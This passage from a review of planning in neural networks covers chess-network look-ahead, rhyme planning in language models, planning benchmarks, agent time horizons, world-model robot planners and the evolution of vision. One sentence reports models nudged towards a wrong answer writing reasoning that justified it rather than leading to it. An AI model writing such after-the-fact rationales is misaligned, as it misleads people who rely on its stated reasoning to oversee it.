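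A sceptic could also say that the network recognises the knight sacrifice and the rook's checkmate as one familiar pattern in which h4 is important. The heads that follow piece movements are evidence against pure memorisation, since they apply to any arrangement of pieces. But the experiments don't show that the network works out the position after the first move and then uses it to work out the next, as a rollout would.

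In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) sorted longer puzzles by which moves end on the same square. The head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the opponent captures on the square of the first move and the third move goes elsewhere, as in the knight sacrifice. When all three moves end on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. The network's behaviour also depended on whether checkmate was near. The network seems to have several mechanisms for different tactical situations, whereas a search program would use one procedure for all of them.

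Within a given type of puzzle, though, Cruz found signs that the network treats the third, fifth and seventh moves similarly, and the head in the twelfth layer was important for the later moves too. The seventh move, the player's fourth, appears to be near the limit of how far ahead the network looks. A probe predicted that move's destination with low accuracy, though it did better than the same kind of probe on a random network.

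The results for the opponent's replies are harder to explain, because any real line of play has to include them. Probes found some information about the replies, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the squares of the player's own moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

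Cruz also studied 609 puzzles to see how the network handles alternative lines. Disturbing the squares that belong to one line often made the network choose the first move of the other. This suggests that the network keeps more than one continuation available and that its choice depends on them, which is closer to search than anything in the original study.

None of this amounts to planning in the strict sense, because Leela's network, like the ResNet, can't use extra time.

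## Language models: planning within one pass and across many

Like Leela's policy network, which gives one move per pass, a language model gives only the next token. Rhyming verse is a convenient test of whether the model looks further ahead, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the previous line, and the words before it have to lead up to it.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts two ways a model can write a rhyming line. It can improvise, writing one word at a time and finding a rhyme when it reaches the end, or it can plan, selecting the rhyming word first and writing the line to fit.

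### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, sometimes plans. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To find out how the model chose "rabbit", the researchers trained a second network to reproduce its calculations with about 30 million units called features. Few features are active at any moment, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. Tracing back from "rabbit", they found that features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

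They then changed these features and let the model continue. With "rabbit" suppressed, it ended the line with "habit" much more often and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The researchers could also insert a word that didn't rhyme. After a line about the silver moon's gentle light, inserting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the carrot poem, changing the features worked only when done at the line break.

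The planned word also shaped the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like".

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the method may have missed the relevant features. They say that their tools give a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published examples from those successes.

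Later passes can use the plan formed at the line break, although the network itself keeps nothing between passes. In a model of this kind, the activations at any point in the text depend only on the text up to that point. Every later pass therefore recomputes the same activations at the line break or reads a stored copy of them, so each word of the second line can draw on the same plan.

### Why reading a future word is not enough

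*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) proposes two conditions for latent planning. The first, forward planning, requires the model to have an internal representation of a future word or concept that causes it to produce that word later. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to also cause the model to write a context that prepares for the word. A model that continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent "Austin" early, but it would write "is" whether or not it did, so it meets only the first condition.

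Many earlier studies treated a probe's ability to predict a future word from a model's activations as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen object that if a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many later numbers from its activations, even though the model only has to add two each time.

They also tested this objection by giving models the first sentence of a story and asking for a second sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3-8B, a probe could often predict which of four common animals would appear before the model had written anything, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the activations at the end of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the story switched to the other animal less than 10% of the time, and the animal usually stayed the same.

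The first sentence may make some animals more likely than others, so that the probe predicts the same animal the model writes. The model also had little need to choose an animal in advance. One continuation mentioned "a small, curious fox", but many animals could be small and curious.

### "A" or "an"

To test both conditions, Hanna and Ameisen used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The model can choose reliably between "a" and "an" only if it has already worked out the noun. Of their 458 sentences, 353 needed "a". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored the two articles separately.

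The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a". Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters got some of the "an" sentences right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% right. Missing knowledge does not explain the failures. In a similar test with "is" and "are", small models wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it in time to choose the verb.

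The researchers found features for words like "accountant" that were active before the model wrote "a" or "an". Switching these features off made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an", making these features five times as strong greatly raised the probability of "an", even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Strengthening random features did not help.

The researchers tested whether the features for "accountant" are merely associated with the word "an" and promote it directly, by changing these features while holding all the others fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, including some that promote "a" or "an". A Spanish version of the test, with *el* and *la*, worked less well, apparently because the models had few features for the planned nouns.

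### How far ahead the rhyme reaches

Choosing between "a" and "an" requires looking ahead by one word. To test planning over a longer span, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete rhyming couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The larger models followed the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

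The researchers found little backward planning. If a model writes towards a rhyme, the line it produces should make that rhyme easier to reach. They removed the last word from lines written with and without the inserted rhyme, then had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the new lines had not prepared for it any better than the old ones. The models mostly seemed to improvise, using the sound from the first line when they neared the end of the second. Some larger models did prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

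In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared three families of models. In the largest model of each, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break. But when they replaced the activations there with those from a poem with another rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme to match, at best 63% of the time. The same change had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the last word of the first line. The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast between the models is large. Llama has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma, so size alone does not determine whether a model plans its rhymes.

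In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open-weight models and reached the more generous conclusion that this kind of planning is universal from one billion parameters upwards. They took the average difference in activations between two groups of lines, such as those that rhyme with "sick" and those that rhyme with "pain", and added it to the activations at one point. They could make most models switch rhymes this way.

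However, they made the switch at whichever point worked best for each model, and that could be the last word of the first line. A change there may alter the model's record of the sound it has to match. An improvising model needs this record too, so the switch doesn't show that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance. Better evidence comes from another of their tests, in which models had to finish a second line without seeing the first. The models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line did make that rhyme more likely. A short phrase near the end could produce this effect.

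Hanna and Ameisen conclude that latent planning grows with scale, but that models with up to 14 billion parameters seldom plan several tokens ahead. They suggest that ordinary training does little to encourage backward planning, because with teacher forcing the training text supplies the correct "an" even when the model predicts "a". Reinforcement learning on a model's own output would instead make it continue from its own mistakes.

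### Text as working memory

Planning within a pass is not the only way a language model can plan. Suppose a model has to repair a computer program. Its first input, *x*₁, contains the instructions. The model writes *y*₁, a request to run the program's tests. A surrounding program, called a harness, runs them and adds the results, *r*₁. The next input joins all three, and the same happens at each later step:

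*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *y*ₜ + *r*ₜ

The text serves as the loop's memory, as it does in a chain of thought, but it also records what happened when the model acted. Since a network can read only a limited amount of text, the harness eventually has to drop or summarise some of it. If a summary omits a failed repair, the model may well try it again. The harness may also let the model save notes in a file and read them later.

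Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that much of the calculation on multi-step problems takes place in the text the model writes. One task was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. Without writing any steps, the models did little better than chance. When a model wrote out its count, a probe on its activations could predict the final answer only about half the time until the model had counted the last digit, when the probe's accuracy rose above 90%. The model therefore did not have the answer before it finished counting. On easier questions, the activations held early, rough guesses at the answer.

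When a language model has to choose actions, written steps of this kind let it plan in the strict sense, as we would expect from the theory of added serial steps.

A model can write text that reads like a plan without using it as one. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models then often wrote reasoning that justified that answer rather than leading to it. Agents that learn to write predictions before they act can have a related problem. According to *Internalizing the Future* (2026), training on examples in this format can teach an agent the form of a simulation without making its predictions reliable.

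### PlanBench and the case against planning

For several years, the best-known evidence that language models couldn't plan came from PlanBench, a set of problems from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. In its Blocksworld problems, the model has to list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with unrelated words in place of the usual names for the actions and relations.

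*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues, reported that GPT-4 produced correct plans about 12% of the time on average. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), from the same group, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write long reasoning before it answers. The model solved 97.8% of the Blocksworld problems but only 52.8% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems, which keep the same rules and change the words, whereas a system that reasoned only from the rules would do equally well on both.

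Kambhampati argued that language models retrieve and adapt plans from their training data, and that they should propose plans for a separate program to check. In 2024 he also argued on theoretical grounds that a system that takes the same time to produce every token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own", since some problems need far more computation than others.

Like Garfinkel's objection, this applies to a single pass but not to the loop, because a model can write more tokens for a harder problem.

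Scores on PlanBench have since risen a lot. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini-3-flash, working alone, solved about 97% of problems on average across four PlanBench datasets, two of which disguise the names. Smaller or older models solved fewer, with GPT-5-mini averaging 77% and Gemini-2.5-flash 75%.

PlanBench problems are also small. Its Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). The researchers generated 360 new problems across eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks. They tested language models without tools and used a separate program to check every plan, then repeated the test with random strings in place of all the names.

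| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more problems than the best classical planner, and replacing the names with random ones reduced its total by only 14. In four domains it often recognised the puzzle anyway, for example by identifying a grid with pushable objects as Sokoban, which may have helped it there. But its total fell by seven across those four domains and by seven across the four it never recognised, so recognition doesn't explain why it did so well.

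These results refute the claim that language models can solve only problems whose wording they recognise, but they don't show that the models search as a classical planner does. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the target stacks from the bottom up. This method works for any number of blocks and, much like Chapman's Blockhead, needs no search. The language models did best where the same pattern of actions repeats. In Rovers, which involves managing several vehicles and their tasks, Gemini solved 16 of 45 problems and LAMA solved 34.

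The language models also had far more computing power in this comparison. The classical planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory for at most 30 minutes, and they usually finished within seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory.

### When notes do not help

A model with somewhere to write must still be able to organise a search. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters on eight kinds of planning question. Some concerned a single step, such as what an action would change, while others concerned everything that could ever happen, such as whether a certain state is reachable.

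In one condition, the models worked inside a harness with four files for recording states still to explore, states already visited, dead ends and possible answers. A standard search program keeps the same records. For seven of the eight models with a working setup, the files didn't improve overall accuracy over ordinary written reasoning.

The researchers then looked for the step that failed. Qwen3.5-27B could use the result of a search much better than it could set one up. On reachability questions, it was right 57% of the time with written reasoning and 70% of the time when given a complete, correct list of the reachable states. When it was asked to write a program that would produce the list, accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the program described the puzzle wrongly or listed the wrong states. But whenever one of its programs produced a correct list, on any of the eight kinds of question,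 the final answer was correct too.

This is compatible with the high scores of Gemini and GPT-5. A model can solve a planning problem by finding one route to the goal, which a familiar method may supply, but to establish that a state is unreachable it has to rule out every route. The models that Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested were also much weaker than the best commercial ones.

*Planning with Transformers* (2026) addresses the gap between what a looped transformer could compute in theory and how well language models plan in practice. It proposes putting the network inside a fixed planning loop, where it only has to recognise patterns at each step. Such a system might plan well, but a designer would have supplied part of the procedure.

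### Longer tasks and unfamiliar games

Planning puzzles state all the rules in advance, but most work doesn't. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how models do on longer and more realistic tasks, mainly in software. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model works.

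GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a task-completion time horizon of about 3.5 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the figure shows only that the model had reached the limit of the test.

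A longer horizon needn't mean that a model looks further ahead. Suppose a 16-hour task consists of 16 one-hour steps, and an error in any step makes the whole task fail. A model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time has a horizon of one hour. It could reach 16 hours through reliability alone, by succeeding at each step about 96% of the time, because 0.96¹⁶ is about one half. Noticing and repairing mistakes would also lengthen the horizon.

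Agents seem to benefit from planning the whole job on some tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, cites a study that compared agents that wrote a complete plan and revised it only when necessary with agents that reasoned afresh before every action. On well-defined tasks with data tools, the two groups were equally accurate, but the agents with a complete plan used a third to half as many tokens.

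ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to testing agency. The games have no instructions, so a player has to learn what the controls do by trying them, work out the goal and reach it in few moves. People can solve all the games.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6, according to the revised version of its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published on 3 September, ARC Prize reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the context (the text the network receives).

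The 37-point difference therefore comes from the loop around the network, and it is larger than Claude Opus 5's entire score. In a game without instructions, a player has to rely mostly on what it learned from its early moves. If a harness loses that information or stores it badly, a stateless network can't recover it.

### What the scores show about agency and scale

A system that discovers the rules of an unfamiliar game, identifies the goal and reaches it efficiently behaves as an agent in the sense used here. At least for the best systems, this is hard to reconcile with LeCun's remark that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcomes of their actions. But the agent consists of the network, the accumulated text and the harness, so its success doesn't show that a single pass through the network can plan.

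The scores also don't show how the system chose its moves. If a company trained its model on similar games, some apparent planning may be a solution amortised during training. A system can also perform well with a poor model of the world. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes networks that learned to give almost flawless driving directions for New York City, even though their internal map of the city contained impossible routes.

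It is even harder to say how much of the progress came from scale. Kokotajlo's prediction was about larger networks and longer training, but companies have also changed how they train models. Much of the recent progress in reasoning, programming and computer use came from reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, according to Transformer. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains why GPT-5 solved 205 problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Tools and harnesses also improved over the same period.

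To isolate the effect of scale, researchers would have to train networks of different sizes in the same way and run them in the same harness. The closest comparison here comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues, who tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The larger models were much better at predicting what a single action would do, but hardly better at working out what a long series of actions could reach.

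## Direct comparisons of learned policies and planners with learned models

A language model that acts in the world has to learn both to predict what its actions will do and to combine those predictions into a plan. In a planner with a learned model, the network learns only to predict, and a programmer writes the procedure that combines the predictions and chooses an action.

### The planning loop

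V-JEPA 2-AC, a controller for a robot arm, works this way. As *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes, it receives a picture of the goal and then repeats these steps:

1. An encoder network turns the current camera image into a list of numbers, *z*, and the goal picture into another list, *z*_g.
2. The program draws many random sequences of arm movements.
3. For each sequence, the dynamics model produces a rollout, which here is a series of predicted lists.
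4. The program scores each sequence by adding up the differences between the final predicted list and *z*_g. A lower score is better.
5. It draws new sequences close to the best ones and scores those, several times over.
6. The robot carries out the first movement of the resulting plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

Suppose the arm starts at 0 and moves along a line, and the goal is at 5. The program tries single movements of −2, 1, 3 and 6, which would leave the arm 7, 4, 2 and 1 away from the goal. It keeps the best two, 3 and 6, and samples the next movements around their average, 4.5.

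The dynamics model is a 24-layer transformer, and the repetition comes from the loop around it. The system plans in the strict sense, since trying more sequences can improve its choice. This works only as far as the predictions are right. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns that a planner actively searches for its model's errors. The sequence with the best predicted ending, out of thousands, may be one whose effects the model predicted wrongly.

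The encoder learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and the dynamics model learned from about 62 hours of robot video without reward or success labels. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), planning one action takes about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a planner that predicts whole images.

Other designs use a learned model differently. DeepMind's MuZero runs a tree search over predicted rewards, position values and likely moves, without predicting what the board or screen will look like. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. The Dreamer systems, from Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use rollouts from the learned model to train a policy, which then acts without searching, much as Xing and colleagues propose for PAN. DreamerV3 learned without human examples to collect diamonds in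 Minecraft, which requires a long chain of subtasks.

### Six methods on 23 datasets

*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a planner of this kind with five methods that learn a policy. LeCun, a co-author, advocates such planners. All six methods learned from reward-free recordings of an agent moving around and then had to reach new goals.

The planner is PLDM. GCBC, the simplest of the other methods, imitates the recorded actions that led to a given place. GCIQL and CRL learn which actions make a goal easier to reach, and HIQL adds a second policy that picks intermediate goals. HILP learns a map on which the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them, and a policy for moving in any direction on that map.

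The first environment has two rooms joined by a door, and the goal is always in the other room. With three million recorded steps of good data, the planner did worst. The researchers then removed every recording in which the agent went through the door.

| Method | Success with good data | Success with no trips through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100% | 100% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
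| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM (planner) | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The planner's lead over HIQL in the last column is within the variation between training runs. HILP's perfect score matters more because HILP, a policy with no dynamics model, was much more reliable than the planner at reaching goals that required joining pieces of experience from different recordings. A good map of distances can therefore serve some of the functions that the composability argument attributes to a dynamics model.

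With only a few thousand recorded steps, the planner succeeded almost half the time, more often than any policy. The planner and HILP also held up best when the recordings were short or the recorded agent had moved at random. The other four methods learn from pairs of places within one recording, and such recordings contain few examples of distant goals. A dynamics model can learn from any single step, wherever the agent was heading.

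Sobal and colleagues also changed the task from reaching a place to escaping a pursuer. They only had to reverse the sign of the planner's score, so that it searched for plans that ended far from the pursuer. HILP could reverse its direction of travel but escaped less often than the planner. The other methods can only go to a goal, so the researchers could not test them.

Planning had its clearest advantage in new mazes. The researchers trained each method on between 5 and 40 small layouts and tested it on 40 others. Only the planner succeeded reliably, and it did so even after training on just five layouts. Every method had succeeded at least 97% of the time on a single fixed maze, so the policies could learn a maze but did not transfer that skill to new ones. In these tests, the planner used convolution and kept its predictions in the same spatial layout as the maze. Convolution also helped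 the Sokoban networks, so it may account for part of the planner's advantage.

In the two-room environment, the planner took 13.4 seconds per episode and GCIQL took 0.12. All these environments are simple, and Sobal and colleagues leave open whether the results would apply to physical robots.

### Joining predictions over longer spans

A planner that looks ahead one small step at a time has trouble with distant goals because errors accumulate and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially. The score can also be misleading. To move a cup, a robot may first have to reach away from the arm position shown in the goal picture, which worsens the score at first.

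*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) uses two dynamics models. The short-step model predicts the effect of a single movement, and the long-step model predicts the effect of a group of movements, which a network has condensed into a few numbers. The program first plans with the long-step model, then uses the short-step model to reach the first state in that plan. Predicting two seconds ahead takes up to 16 predictions with the short-step model and one with the long-step model. The short-step model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the long-step model was more accurate beyond about one and a half seconds.

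The next table compares both kinds of planner with HIQL, the best of the learned policies on these tasks. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The mazes are larger than those Sobal and colleagues used, and none of the test layouts appeared in training.

| Task | HIQL (policy) | Planner with one model | Planner with two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 55% | 84% | 89% |
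| Push-T, 50 steps | 30% | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T, 75 steps | 20% | 17% | 61% |
| New mazes, 5–8 cells | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| New mazes, 9–12 cells | 73% | 84% | 95% |
| New mazes, 13–16 cells | 48% | 44% | 83% |

At the longest distances, the ordinary planner did slightly worse than the policy. The planner could not use its composable model well over so many steps, so having such a model was not enough. HIQL also did well at reaching nearby goals in unfamiliar mazes, so policies can generalise to new layouts to some extent.

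In both of these dynamics models, the predicted lists describe the world in the same terms. In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), each level learns its own description. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot must walk to a location in a maze. An ordinary planner compares everything in the goal picture, including leg positions, although only the location matters. The higher levels of H-JEPA kept the robot's location but lost most of the information about its leg positions, which change too quickly to predict far ahead. With three levels, success rose from 18% to 73%, and planning took less computing time.

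Both changes seem to matter. The design with a shared description reached only about half of H-JEPA's success rate in this maze. The three-level model succeeded about 22% of the time when it planned at the lowest level alone but scored the results in a higher level's terms. Adding a fourth level reduced success to 63%, and in Push-T even the third level lowered it, probably because the recordings were too short to train that level properly.

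### Scale and real robots

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, tested how planners of this kind improve with scale. They trained dynamics models with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 types of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly with training compute *C*, following

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(*α* − *γ* ln *C*)

where *E* is the error that no amount of compute would remove, and the researchers fit *A*, *α* and *γ* to the results. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. It also suggested that the largest models were already close to *E* with the current data.

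Lower prediction error didn't always bring better planning. When the robot had to reach around an obstacle, smaller models often beat larger ones. The models had trained on rollouts of only two steps. When the last part of training was repeated with ten-step rollouts and sharper images, success rose steadily with compute. Because both changed at once, this comparison doesn't show how much the longer rollouts contributed. Pushing an object to a target took more compute than reaching, and no model managed it with fewer than about 10²² training operations.

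They also used a real robot arm to compare their planner with two vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

| System | Goal given as | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀-FAST (policy) | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ (policy) | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | picture | 60% | 30% | 21% |
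| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | picture | 67% | 50% | 27% |

The policies did best on the hardest task and failed on easier ones. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because the robot data the policies learned from consists mostly of picking and placing, and rarely includes words such as "lift". A planner that works from a picture doesn't depend on the wording.

The two-level planner had ranked differently on pick-and-place, successfully moving a cup in 70% of trials and a box in 60%, compared with 68% and 36% for π₀.₅. The one-level V-JEPA 2-AC failed every time. The larger RoboJEPA models sometimes succeeded with a single level, so scale may partly compensate for the missing hierarchy, although the tasks and training data differed.

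### Trading search for training

If a policy can store the results of a search, more training should reduce the need to search. Andy Jones measured this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). He trained programs like AlphaZero to play Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board, on boards of up to 9 × 9. With ten times as much computing in training, a program could reach the same playing strength with about one-fifteenth as much computing during play.

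Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how many moves the program will play. Suppose training takes a million units of compute and each move takes 15. Training with ten times as much compute uses nine million more units but reduces each move to 1 unit, so it reduces total compute if the program plays more than about 643,000 moves.

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues at DeepMind removed parts of MuZero's search in control tasks, Atari games and 9 × 9 Go to find out where search helps. Search helped most during training, when it gave the network better moves to imitate and better experience to learn from. Shallow searches usually did as well as deep ones, except on the hardest reasoning tasks, and planning alone was not enough to make the system generalise well.

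The best-known example of a policy trained to imitate the results of search comes from chess. Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters on positions from ten million games, labelled by the chess engine Stockfish. The network scores each legal move and plays the best one, without looking at any later position. It reached a rating of 2895 against people in fast games on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers later reported in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) that a network better suited to the board could match this strength with about a thirtieth of the computation.

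Stockfish is a search program, so this network, like Leela's, learned by imitating a planner. Hex and chess also have the same rules and board in training and in play, so the trade-off Jones found between training compute and search compute may not hold for an agent in a new maze. The policies Sobal and colleagues tested mostly failed in new mazes, no matter how well they had learned the training mazes.

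### Language-model agents that learn recipes

Language models have no built-in procedure for joining predictions. *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how they acquire one. It trained models from random weights on an invented world of recipes to control everything the models had seen.

In each task, the model gets ingredients, some of them useless, and has to make a given product. It combines ingredients, receives the result and continues. It must have learned the recipes in training. To make a Star Elixir, for example, it needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix. A Ruby Matrix needs Nymph Gel and Quartz Solution, and Nymph Gel needs two materials it already has. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, medium tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 or more.

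Some models learned to give the next action directly. Others first wrote out the chain of recipes, working back from the product to something they could make immediately. Writing out the chain raised average success on short tasks from 89.5% to 98.9%, and raised it by 39 percentage points on medium tasks and 46 on long ones. The models that answered directly learned faster at first but plateaued at a lower success rate.

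Men and colleagues attribute the improvement to an internal world model. But the written chain also lets a network do more serial computation, and the training text showed the models how to work backwards. To isolate the effect of predicting states, researchers would have to give the direct models the same number of extra tokens without any recipes.

Another experiment varied the length of the training tasks. Models trained only on short tasks solved 90% of new short ones, 0.4% of medium ones and no long ones. They had learned individual recipes but didn't join them into longer chains. Adding 5% of the available medium-length examples raised success on medium tasks to 45%. Adding 5% of the long examples helped less, with the models solving about 11% of long tasks at least once in eight attempts.

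Sobal and colleagues' planner could reach distant goals after learning from short recordings because its program applies the dynamics model as many times as needed. The language models had to learn this repetition from examples. They needed only a few of medium length, which fits the earlier finding that an even mix of easy and hard puzzles helps a transformer learn to search.

Models trained only on good solutions averaged 79% across all task lengths. When two thirds of the solution styles in the training data were poor, such as picking ingredients without working out what was needed, the average fell to 15%. Further training on long tasks, with a reward only for finishing, left the average at 14%, since a single reward at the end doesn't identify which of many actions were right. Training the model to match a better model's choices at every step raised the average to 34%.

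### Differences in goals, data and design

A planner also receives help that a policy may not. Its designer supplies a score, usually the distance to a goal picture, and can change the task by changing the score, as in the pursuit test. A picture can contain much more information than an instruction. Researchers made the goal pictures for RoboJEPA by moving the arm through a prepared motion and placing the object by hand where the gripper could hold it. The picture therefore shows exactly how the arm should end up, while a policy told to "lift the cup" has to work that out.

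The systems were also trained on different data. The two-level planner used about 130 hours of robot recordings, roughly 1/77 of the data used to train the π policies, but its encoder had already been trained on internet video. Even comparisons between planners can mix several changes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that methods that plan at several timescales usually also change the type of model or how it learns. It also cites work in which search remained the bottleneck even with a strong model, so a planner can fail even when its predictions are good.

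The comparison between one-level and two-level planning on the robot arm is better controlled, because both planners used the same kind of short-step model, trained on the same data. In Push-T, a larger network did not bring the one-level planner up to the two-level planner's performance. These results isolate the value of planning over longer steps, but they don't compare planning with a policy.

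To test whether planning at the time of action helps, researchers could train a policy to imitate a planner's choices, giving it the same encoder, recordings and goal pictures, and then compare the two in new mazes. Sobal and colleagues suggest training policies this way where speed matters. If the policy did as well as the planner, the benefit would have come from what it learned from the planner, and the agent would not need to search when it acts. If the policy did worse only in new mazes, that would be much stronger evidence that planning at the time of action helps than any of the present comparisons give.

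## Evolutionary simulations and fossils: when planning gives an advantage

Planning takes time and energy, so natural selection favours it only where it leads an animal to better choices than habit does. Malcolm MacIver, a neuroscientist and engineer at Northwestern University, argues that for vertebrates the advantage of planning depended on how far they could see. When vertebrates began to move from water onto land, about 380 million years ago, their visual range grew roughly a hundredfold. They could see predators and prey long before they had to act, which gave them time to compare possible futures. MacIver calls this the Buena Vista hypothesis, from the Spanish for "good view".

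### Eyes in water and in air

The idea came from the black ghost knifefish, which hardly uses its eyes and hunts at night by sensing disturbances in an electric field that it generates. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Did Life Move to Land?* (2017), MacIver expected it to detect water fleas in a much smaller space than a fish that hunts by sight, but the two spaces were about the same size. In shallow fresh water, light travels only 10 centimetres to two metres before the water scatters or absorbs it, compared with 25 to 100 kilometres in air. A larger eye therefore helps little under water, and it uses a lot of energy. If early land vertebrates relied on seeing through air, their eyes should have grown.

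MacIver, Schmitz and colleagues tested this prediction on 59 fossil animals with measurable skulls and eye sockets in *Massive increase in visual range preceded the origin of terrestrial vertebrates* (2017). They repeated the analysis on 1,000 possible family trees, according to *The eyes have it* (Association of Optometrists, 2017). The average eye socket grew from 13 to 36 millimetres. *Evolution of eyes, not limbs, led fish onto land* (EARTH Magazine) gives the duration of this growth as about 12 million years. The average socket was only 14 millimetres in a group that later returned to the water.

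The eyes grew before the animals had fingers and toes, while they still lived mainly in water. They also moved from the sides of the head to the top. MacIver and colleagues suggest that these animals hunted like crocodiles, watching the shore from just above the surface, and that those with limbs that could reach the prey they saw there had an advantage. *Parmastega*, described in 2019, fits this sequence. *The origin of blinking in both mudskippers and tetrapods* lists it among several animals from the water's edge with raised eyes on top of the skull.

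The researchers estimated how far the animals could see by adapting a model that combines eye anatomy with the available light and the clarity of the water or air.

| | Smaller eye | Larger eye |
|---|---|---|
| In water | just over 6 m | nearly 7 m |
| In air | 200 m | 600 m |

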